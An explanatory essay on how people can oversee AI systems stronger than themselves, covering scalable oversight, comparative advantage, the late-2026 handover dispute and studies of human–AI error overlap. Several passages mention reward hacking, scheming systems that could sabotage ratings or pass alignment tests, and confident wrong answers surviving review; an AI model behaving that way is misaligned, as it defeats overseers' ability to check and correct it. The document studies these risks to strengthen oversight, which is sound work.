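# Human advantages that could support the oversight of AI systems stronger than people

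## What oversight asks of people and what counts as an advantage

Human oversight of an AI system means checking and directing it, and correcting or stopping it when needed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring, which means watching a system's behaviour against a benchmark, and intervening, which ranges from correcting one output to halting and retraining the system.

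Developers rely on human judgement both before and after they release a system. During training, people label, score or criticise a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they approve of more likely. During evaluation, people decide which tests a model should face and what counts as passing. Once the model is in use, people monitor it, usually with software that flags suspicious cases. Software does much of the routine scoring and flagging, but people choose what it should reward or flag and decide what to do about a flag.

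That works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. An odd-looking move may be brilliant or a blunder, and most graders could not tell which. A wrong grade during training does harm because it reinforces whatever persuaded the grader. The worst case the paper describes is a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system has information showing that they are wrong. The problem becomes widespread with a stronger AI, meaning one that outperforms its human overseers on most of the skills the task requires.

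Oversight can also fail because a system takes too many actions for people to check. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the more central case, in which people could understand any single action if they spent long enough on it. A project then has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, and that limits how subtle a flaw people will find. Reviewers only need to judge how good the given answer is, without knowing the best possible one, but this still takes time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output passes beyond expert understanding. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that human code review had become a bottleneck at the company. Its Claude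 models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Checking a solution is sometimes much easier than producing it. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can substitute a proposed solution back into an equation. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a study of AI in university mathematics, limits this claim to tasks with a bounded check of this kind. Without one, as with a research-level argument, the checker must be nearly as competent as someone who could have done the work. Unfortunately, these are also the tasks on which people are most tempted to use AI.

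### Using AI to help people supervise AI

Scalable oversight, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, covers methods that use AI help so that people can supervise systems they could not judge unaided. Shah and colleagues describe the aim as a verdict as good as the one a person would reach if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. The methods generally replace a question that is too hard for the person with easier ones that they can answer. Developers might, for instance, train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The judge then only has to recognise a subtle flaw once the other copy has explained it, rather than find it. Debate, decomposition and similar schemes divide the work differently, but all ultimately rely on human judgement. Shah and colleagues allow that people may be systematically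 biased even on fairly simple questions, and that the method would then need to correct for this.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried out sandwiching, a way of testing such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than the experts. The participants work with the model but without the experts, who mark the result at the end. In the first trial, an answer key stood in for the experts, and participants chatted with an unreliable assistant about exam questions and about long stories they had no time to read. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone. The results cover only four people per task and 100 questions, and the assistants of 2022 were far weaker than today's. The design also needs experts or answer keys that are better than the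 model, and the hard case for oversight is when nobody has them. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Comparative advantage, and why it is not enough

If an AI is better than people at every part of a job, it may seem that people have nothing left to add. Economists have a standard reply. To have an absolute advantage is to be better at a task than someone else. To have a comparative advantage is to give up less other work than someone else in order to do it, and a person can have that while being worse at the task. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour either reviewing documents or writing them:

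| | Reviews per hour | Documents written per hour | What one review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | half a document |
| Person | 4 | 1 | a quarter of a document |

The AI has the absolute advantage in both jobs, because it reviews 25 times as fast as the person and writes 50 times as fast. But in the time each takes to do one review, the AI could write half a document and the person only a quarter of one, so the person has the comparative advantage in reviewing. Having the person review produces a small gain. Four reviews by the person free 2.4 minutes of the AI's hour, enough for it to write two more documents, whereas the person would have written only one in the time those reviews took.

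This reasoning holds however much AI improves, as long as the supply of AI is limited by some constraint that does not bind people, such as computing power. Under that condition, everyone always has a comparative advantage at something, as Noah Smith points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. That guarantee is valuable for employment, which is Smith's subject. It is much less valuable for oversight because someone completely unskilled at a task can still have a comparative advantage in it, as Econlib, an online economics library, explains.

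People who write about AI often use "comparative advantage" to mean something other than what economists mean by it. Anthropic calls research taste and judgement an area of human comparative advantage "for now", which only makes sense if the company means that people are still better at it. The writer David Oks, in a passage quoted in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, uses the term to ask whether adding a person can improve what the AI would produce alone. That is close to complementarity, where people and AI together judge better than either does alone. Oversight needs this kind of benefit, which comparative advantage in the economic sense does not provide.

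A reviewer with a comparative advantage can still make the work worse by making mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 100 documents and 10 of them contain a serious error. The reviewer repairs 3 of those 10 but misreads 5 of the 90 sound documents and introduces errors into them, leaving 12 faulty documents. The reviewer still has a comparative advantage because their time costs the same as before.

More generally, let *p* be the share of documents that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty ones that the reviewer repairs, and *f* the share of sound ones that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. A reviewer who repairs 30% of faulty documents can afford to spoil about 3.3% of the sound ones when the AI errs in one document out of ten. When the AI errs in one out of a hundred, the allowance drops to about 0.3%. So a reviewer whose own habits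 have not changed at all can go from a help to a hindrance because the AI improved. (The formula counts all errors alike. A reviewer who stops one disaster at the price of several small blemishes is still worth having, so it matters which errors people catch as well as how many.)

Human reviewers sometimes make sound work worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence of people overriding accurate system outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that unstructured human review of a stronger system creates false assurance. An organisation that believes it has a check may skip other precautions that it might take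 if it knew it had none.

Even on cost alone, comparative advantage does not determine who will do the checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let an AI attempt it and check the result, repeating until an attempt succeeds. Considered alone, each step should go to whichever option is cheaper. But an AI can also run several steps in a row while a person checks only the final output, which saves the cost of checking the steps in between. Under some conditions, the cheapest arrangement therefore gives a step to the AI no matter how large the human advantage on it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the cost of verification, which rises with experts' wages and with the time an error can go undiscovered. Where that cost is too high, firms have an incentive to deploy AI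 agents even though they cannot afford human oversight of them. Such savings may reduce quality. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies production in which the qualities of tasks multiply, so one poor step lowers the value of all the others.

### Four sources of advantage

An advantage that people bring to oversight must make the result better or more legitimate. It can come from skill, information, physical position or standing, meaning the right to decide. A hospital has examples of all four. A radiologist may have the skill to read a certain kind of scan better than the software does. A nurse may have information that a patient has shared with nobody else, such as having stopped taking a drug, and it would help any clinician equally, whatever their skill. Someone at the bedside is in a position to look at the patient, touch them and disconnect a pump. The patient has the standing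 to refuse treatment, even if they understand less medicine than anyone else in the room.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) similarly separates occupational tasks that a person performs more effectively from those that a person must perform for legal or institutional reasons. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The knowledge comes from skill and information, and much of the power comes from position and standing. Self-control and good intentions are mainly conditions for human advantages to be useful, rather than advantages over AI themselves, because a bored or bribed overseer wastes whatever advantages they have.

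Greater AI capability directly threatens human advantages in skill, information and physical position. Better training closes gaps in skill. An AI system can get information from sensors and records or by asking the nurse, and robots and networked controls can let it act at the bedside. Greater capability does not threaten standing in the same way, because being better at a decision does not by itself confer the right to make it. Software that correctly predicts a patient's answer has not obtained the patient's consent, as consent is ordinarily understood.

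People can still lose their standing, sometimes by choice. The extreme case is handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems final authority over society's decisions. People can also keep their formal authority but lose the power to use it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an organisation that routinely ignores its overseer's objections. Not understanding the AI's work can have much the same effect. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that the AI did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the output, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems slightly too strong, since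 an approver can at least be held to account afterwards, but the right to reject an output is of little use to someone who cannot judge it.

### Tests for an anchor

An anchor is a human advantage that an oversight scheme is designed to depend on. A real advantage can still make a poor anchor, so it has to pass some further tests.

A human advantage has to improve outcomes compared with what the AI would have done without the person. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition, from lowest to highest: people take over when the system fails, people detect its errors, or people and the system together outperform either alone. Even the lowest level can be worthwhile if failures are rare and terrible. When the advantage is a person's standing, accuracy is too narrow a measure because the outcome also includes legitimacy, which gives those affected reason to accept a decision as rightful.

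Someone or something also has to recognize when to use the advantage. If people are right and the AI is wrong in one case out of fifty, this helps only if the oversight scheme can pick out that case. Deciding case by case whose answer to use is called routing. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one member, the system acts on it; if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, restricting the person's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate. But the method sends people the cases in which the system is unsure, so it offers little protection against confident mistakes. Routing by people's own sense of their competence is unreliable for a different reason. According to *Ascertaining Learning*, people judge their own comprehension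 badly, and the least competent judge it worst.

It also matters how long an advantage lasts. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability widens, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites research that treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of that gap. Success today therefore doesn't guarantee success when the gap is wider. A short-lived advantage may still be worth building on if its users know what would end it and keep checking for the signs. Shah and colleagues plan only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several steps of scaling, and leave more powerful systems for later.

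Finally, the advantage has to hold under pressure from deadlines, employers, and anyone, including an AI system, who would gain by bypassing the overseer. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and warn that attackers can target the oversight arrangement itself. Naming a human reviewer in a job description doesn't show whether the advantage will hold under these pressures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* proposes that regulators instead set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that the person and the machine together must detect. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask those responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work that depended on it would stop until they could.

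## Four views on how long people can oversee stronger AI

People who agree that AI is overtaking its human overseers disagree about how long oversight can last. Some hold that people will always have authority over conflicts of values, because authority is not a skill. Others think human advantages are shrinking, but that researchers can find and use those that remain. Supporters of handover think human control should end once AI makes better decisions than people. Still others doubt that greater capability alone will put AI in control, and expect supervising AI to become the main human job. These views overlap, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for parts of two that seem opposed.

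### Authority that does not depend on skill

In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the more accurate reader of the test, human or machine. Setting a country's immigration policy requires judgement, as does settling a dispute between someone who wants to play music and a neighbour who wants quiet. These are conflicts between values or rights, and Schneier thinks they have no factual answer.

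The argument for a permanent human role is that some questions have no correct answer apart from what people decide, so an AI cannot be better than people at finding the answer, as it can be at finding tumours. Someone still has to settle these questions, and the people who must live with the result have the right to do so. Greater intelligence does not give an AI that right, just as it does not give a person extra votes on the noise rules in their neighbourhood. If this argument is correct, people would keep this role no matter how much AI improved.

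For factual work, by contrast, Schneier expects that machines will eventually do most tasks best without human help, as happened in chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the best human player in the 1990s. For a while afterwards, a good player with a good program could beat either one alone, but now the best program wins on its own. Even in government, he imagines that once people have agreed on the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back.

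Amodei's position is more demanding than Schneier's because it also covers questions on which an AI would decide better, and it openly accepts worse decisions as a result. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a November 2026 statement in which he wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security". He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-government. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

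Both face a difficulty because public decisions usually mix facts and values. An immigration policy depends on what people want their country to be like and on forecasts about wages and housing. If an AI makes all the forecasts and drafts all the options, the people choosing among them may have little left to decide. Schneier's arrangement has a similar weakness, because a machine that sends back the hard cases must first recognise them, and so it partly controls when anyone consults a person.

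### Shrinking advantages that researchers can still use

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, treat the value of human judgement as something to measure. An AI can be more accurate than people overall but less accurate on some cases. Routing those cases to people can improve accuracy if something, such as the AI's own low confidence, identifies them in advance. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on fact-checking and found that combining people and AI was more accurate than using either alone.

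They give several reasons to expect people to remain useful as AI improves. The simplest is that people and AI systems have different weaknesses. An AI in training may learn to earn good marks by exploiting flaws in the marking, which researchers call reward hacking. A trick that fools an AI marker may not fool a person, and vice versa, so a team of both should be harder to fool. AI ability is also uneven, and a system that is better overall may do surprisingly badly on some problems.

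Another reason, Jain and colleagues point out, is that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. Human values also keep changing, and the researchers doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Schneier's argument is similar, but it is about who should decide, while theirs is about who is right. An AI that predicted preferences almost perfectly would therefore weaken their argument more than his.

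Their remaining reason is trust. AI systems might learn to scheme, or pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative, and could then sabotage their ratings of other systems. People can scheme too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and guarding against those who abuse that trust. This argument holds even if AI systems are better judges than people, because a moderately accurate checker who is certainly not colluding with the system may be more useful than an excellent one who might be.

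Jain and colleagues also expect the human role to change. Even if AI systems did all the rating of outputs during training, people could still supply the examples that teach the AI raters and test how well they rate. People could also write a model's "constitution", the set of principles that AI raters apply. A small amount of human judgement, including any mistakes in it, would then influence a very large number of AI decisions.

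The paper calls complementarity a "moving target" that may not last, so researchers must keep measuring it as both people and systems change. Measuring it will get harder because it requires correct answers from experts, and for some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no good way to get them. The paper describes a future in which AI alone consistently beats human–AI teams as the default trajectory, and says there would then be little reason to keep people in most decisions. Amodei's position on legitimacy, by contrast, implies that people would still take part in decisions about how society governs itself, even if they made the results worse.

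### Human control as a temporary stage

The case for ending human control appeals to the lives that better decisions would save. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, attributes the central idea to Amodei and others. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Some decisions, such as how to drive, treat a disease or prevent a disaster, have results that people can measure in lives.
2. AI will come to make these decisions demonstrably better than any person.
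3. From then on, keeping a person in charge costs lives that the AI would have saved.
4. To accept those deaths for the sake of human control is irrational, and perhaps unethical.

Proponents usually cite self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all. Amodei told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, though it would need time to adapt.

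Giving an AI control of a car is far short of handover. A supporter who argues from one to the other must add that governing, like driving, is mainly a matter of producing good results, and that people could become confident enough in an AI to trust it with all the governing. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She found few concrete accounts of what this would mean in practice. One comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who seems to her to favour a version he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones people intended, he would let it arrange the world as it saw fit.

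Handover could also take weaker forms. In *AI*, a newsletter post on handoverism, Parekh (2026) shows five visions of AI control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and leaves them to run everything else.

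Both the driving argument and Alexander's depend on human oversight before handover, because the AI's superiority has to be demonstrable and people have to satisfy themselves that it is aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that an AI is aligned. People would have to judge the most capable system yet built on the question where a mistake would matter most, and a scheming system would have every reason to pass the test. Handover therefore requires people, perhaps with AI help, to be very good overseers until they give up control.

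A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that human control causes *D* more deaths a year than AI control would, and that a handover to a hostile AI would kill *L* people. Waiting another year costs *D* lives, but it is worth it if a year of further testing reduces the probability of a disastrous handover by more than *D*/*L*. If *D* is one million and *L* is eight billion, that threshold is only one in 8,000. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.9% would justify the wait eight times over. For driverless cars, the same reasoning favours moving quickly, since a manufacturer can recall a faulty model and the worst case is much smaller. (The calculation counts nothing but lives, and it assumes that another year of testing would really reduce the risk and that nobody else hands over in the meantime.)

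### The handover dispute of late 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people held this belief because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it good. He argued that they had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people, and suggested that five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause much more unemployment than it has. In November he published an adaptation of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily OpenAI's.

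Teslo's essay opens with someone who fits Ball's description. An employee of a large AI company told her that he saw no alternative to rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) existed. He thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped. Rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it was better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most.

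On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees went further and had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. Mills linked this view to Amodei's past remarks and to an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also cited rival executives who were speaking up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

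Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours letting AI complete a good deal of such tasks, but not in every case. In particular, he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

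The distinction between governing and completing a task explains how Amodei can support automation in life-critical work and still oppose handover, but it is less helpful in borderline cases. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills cites, raises the possibility of an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Distributing resources is a large part of governing, even if an AI does it as a well-defined task. Delegating many separate tasks can also amount to handover. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the financial, political and scientific systems around them. Their governments could still exist but no longer be able to supervise much.

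Amodei's critics disagree about whether to believe his denial that he supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer this support from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have endorsed handover much more explicitly. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, so this estimate probably deserves little weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, looked for public statements by Amodei that contradicted the denial and found none. He also calls Axios's framing uncharitable, because people already hand some decisions to AI whenever they let it write code.

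Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects to the appeal to legitimacy itself. Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but Lovely argues that a legitimate process would have started by asking whether to build a technology meant to replace people. Lovely also quotes a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. That is hard to reconcile with never sacrificing legitimacy to efficiency. Amodei has since proposed joint oversight of AI by several democratic governments, which he thinks would take years to arrange.

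A good deal of the quarrel came from treating a forecast as a preference. The table separates the two.

| | Do they expect handover? | Do they want it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee in Teslo's essay | Yes, once superintelligence exists | No, but he prefers it to extinction |
| Some Anthropic staff, according to Mills | Yes | In many cases, if it is safe |
| Scott Alexander, as Teslo reads him | Only discusses what to do if a godlike AI exists | Yes, if the AI is fully aligned |
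| Elon Musk, according to Mills | Expects people to become "like pet Labradors" | Unclear; he also backs technology to enhance the human brain |
| Dean Ball | Rejects the sense of inevitability, but admits he could be wrong | No |
| Dario Amodei | Gives no forecast in his denial | Not for governing society; yes for many tasks |
| Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman | Give no forecast in the remarks above | No |
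| Mowshowitz | Knows of no better plan if companies build superintelligence | No; he would rather nobody built it |

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but thinks that every alternative so far is either worse or "severely unstable" and would not last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. In his opinion, most AI companies have nothing better to offer than handover and know that people do not want it, so they talk about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will find a solution.

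He applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to stop them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak expects people to lose control on the current path.

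Competition is one reason such arrangements might not last. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handover in principle. But roon says organisations that bet on AI have done so well that they all end up speeding it along and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. If that is right, AI could come to rule without anyone deciding that it should, as each company or ministry gives its AI a little more authority to keep up with the rest. Ball partly concedes this, saying that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

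### Supervising AI as the work that remains

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". They mean that it will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but gradually and with people able to direct the process. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan applies this idea to human work.

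Narayanan mainly argues that capability does not lead directly to control. A more capable model first has to become a useful product. People then have to adopt it, and finally organisations, jobs and laws have to change around it, which he expects to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange the factory around the assembly line. AI agents also have a reliability problem. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A business can automate work with the first kind of agent but not the second. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five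 or ten percentage points.

Narayanan then argues that automation changes what people do without making them unnecessary. In software, writing code was perhaps a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to be accountable for it, and AI is not reducing that part. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. He expects evaluation to take up a growing share of the work, because each new capability needs testing in law, journalism and every other field where people might use it. He considers this testing very resistant to automation.

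Narayanan also disputes the usual picture of superintelligence. He says people are limited in most tasks by their learning and tools, not their biology, and AI is one of those tools. On this view, AI could outperform unaided people at everything without making them redundant, because the contest that matters is between people using AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win it, partly by refusing to let AI act alone where that would threaten their control. He considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people dystopian, even if the systems are aligned. Narayanan differs here from Alexander, who finds handover acceptable provided the systems are aligned. Narayanan expects that preventing a future run by AI systems will take hard political work, so his view is as much a goal as a prediction.

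He says the framework applies unless some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves, makes the future unlike the past. He doubts that this is near, partly because he thinks AI lags far behind human creativity outside a few narrow domains. That part of his argument has quickly become dated. Mills reports that by November, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning were convincing industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent. These breakthroughs do less to weaken his argument about evaluation, because mathematics has clear standards of success and he always expected AI to do well on tasks with such standards.

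But some evaluation also has clear standards, and AI is already taking over that work. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was more accurate overall than the human raters. People would then keep the evaluations that depend on judgement, but it is also hardest to show that they do those well. An employer who wants to cut costs may be unwilling to assume that they do. Anthropic's report that human code review had become a bottleneck fits Narayanan's prediction that checking would become a larger part of the work, but a company also has the most reason to replace people at the stage that holds up the rest.

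Narayanan also does not think that people will stay competent automatically. He warns of a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for a task they have not mastered and then loses what little skill they had. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working with AI, and if a day does not exhaust him, he takes it as a sign that he has handed over too much to AI. Few overseers have that much spare time or as much freedom to organise their work.

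### Where the views part

A central factual question is whether people working with AI will keep outperforming AI alone. Schneier's chess example suggests that they will not, at least on factual tasks. Narayanan could answer that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while most work has neither. Jain and colleagues are in between. They found that combining people and AI helps, but they expect the benefit to disappear by default. If it did, the argument that human oversight improves accuracy would mostly fail. The argument from authority would still hold, and so would the argument from distrust of AI, as long as people could still detect sabotage.

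Another question is whether people can work out how far to trust a system that knows more than they do. Supporters of handover need this ability to choose which AI to hand over to and when. Jain and colleagues need it to tell which cases should go to people once no experts can supply correct answers. Without it, handover would be reckless, but human oversight in the meantime would also be weaker than it looks.

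Narayanan and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether a society could keep people in charge if it wanted to. Narayanan thinks laws and politics can keep AI from acting alone, while Mowshowitz expects such arrangements to fail. The outcome depends largely on how much organisations gain by removing people from decisions, and on whether governments can see it happening. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose proposal Mowshowitz describes, wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated.

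Facts alone would not settle all of these disagreements. Suppose an AI had proved aligned and governed better than people do, by human standards. Alexander would let it govern. Amodei, on his stated principles, would not, and Narayanan would still object on grounds of human dignity and democracy. Amodei and Narayanan would then have to say how many lives self-government is worth. Amodei already allows AI to take over some tasks because lives are at stake. He needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't lead him to trade self-determination for security, which is also partly about saving lives.

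People also disagree about who may make the decision. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from, and Lovely thinks the public should have had a say before companies began building such systems. But a majority might vote for handover. If the handover were irreversible, the vote would bind those who opposed it and everyone born later, and someone committed to democratic legitimacy could still question whether a majority has the right to do that.

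## Whether people catch errors that AI reviewers miss

A reviewer can make an AI's answers more accurate only by being right where the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who is right 90% of the time adds nothing when the AI also gets right every case the person does. But a person who is right only half the time could be very useful if that half included the AI's mistakes and somebody could tell which cases those were.

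Three studies have measured how often people catch errors that AI reviewers miss. Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of material, including long stories and difficult science questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that resemble AI oversight, such as judging whether an AI's message is deceptive. Rishub Jain worked on all three studies, so they are not independent. Only the fact-checking study found that adding people raised accuracy by much more than one percentage point.

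### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of cases in which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong. Risk is the share in which the human answer is wrong and the AI's is right:

Ω = Pr(human right and AI wrong)

*R* = Pr(human wrong and AI right)

They put 3,957 questions to people and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three paid online participants answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The results were:

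| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The AI alone is right in 65.3% of cases. In 12.7% of cases the AI is wrong and the human is right (the opportunity, Ω), and in 15.5% the AI is right and the human is wrong (the risk, *R*). Always taking the human answer therefore gives an accuracy of 65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5%. Perfect routing, which takes the human answer in all the opportunity cases and none of the risk cases, gives 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% and removes more than a third of the AI's errors.

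Perfect routing gives only an upper bound on accuracy, because it requires knowing who is right. A real routing rule takes the human answer in a share *s* of the opportunity cases and a share *r* of the risk cases, so its accuracy is *a* + *s*Ω − *rR*. Tossing a coin makes both shares one half and gives 63.9%, which is worse than using the AI alone. With these figures, a rule is more accurate than the AI alone only if it is more than 1.2 times as likely to choose the human answer in an opportunity case as in a risk case.

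Opportunity and risk also vary a lot by subject. Opportunity was relatively large in the tasks about deception. On a small set of questions about when it is right to treat groups differently, people scored 37.9% and Sonnet 84.5%, so risk far exceeded opportunity.

### Whether people and AI make the same mistakes

People answer 62.5% of the questions correctly, and the AI gets 34.7% wrong. If their errors were unrelated, people would be right on 62.5% of the AI's mistakes. Opportunity, the share of all questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right, would then be 21.7%. It is actually 12.7%, because people and AI tend to fail on the same questions.

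But two AI models' errors overlap even more. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. On the questions held back for testing, perfect routing between people and either model would have scored 78.1–79.1%, compared with 74.9% for perfect routing between the two models. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

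This comparison matters because the likeliest replacement for a human reviewer is a second AI. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much another reviewer adds. If *k* reviewers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Two models with a correlation of 0.60 count as 1.25 reviewers, while a model and a human panel with a correlation of 0.41 count as 1.42. By this measure the people add more than the second model does, though in both cases much less than a whole independent vote.

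*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to larger panels. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the equivalent number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

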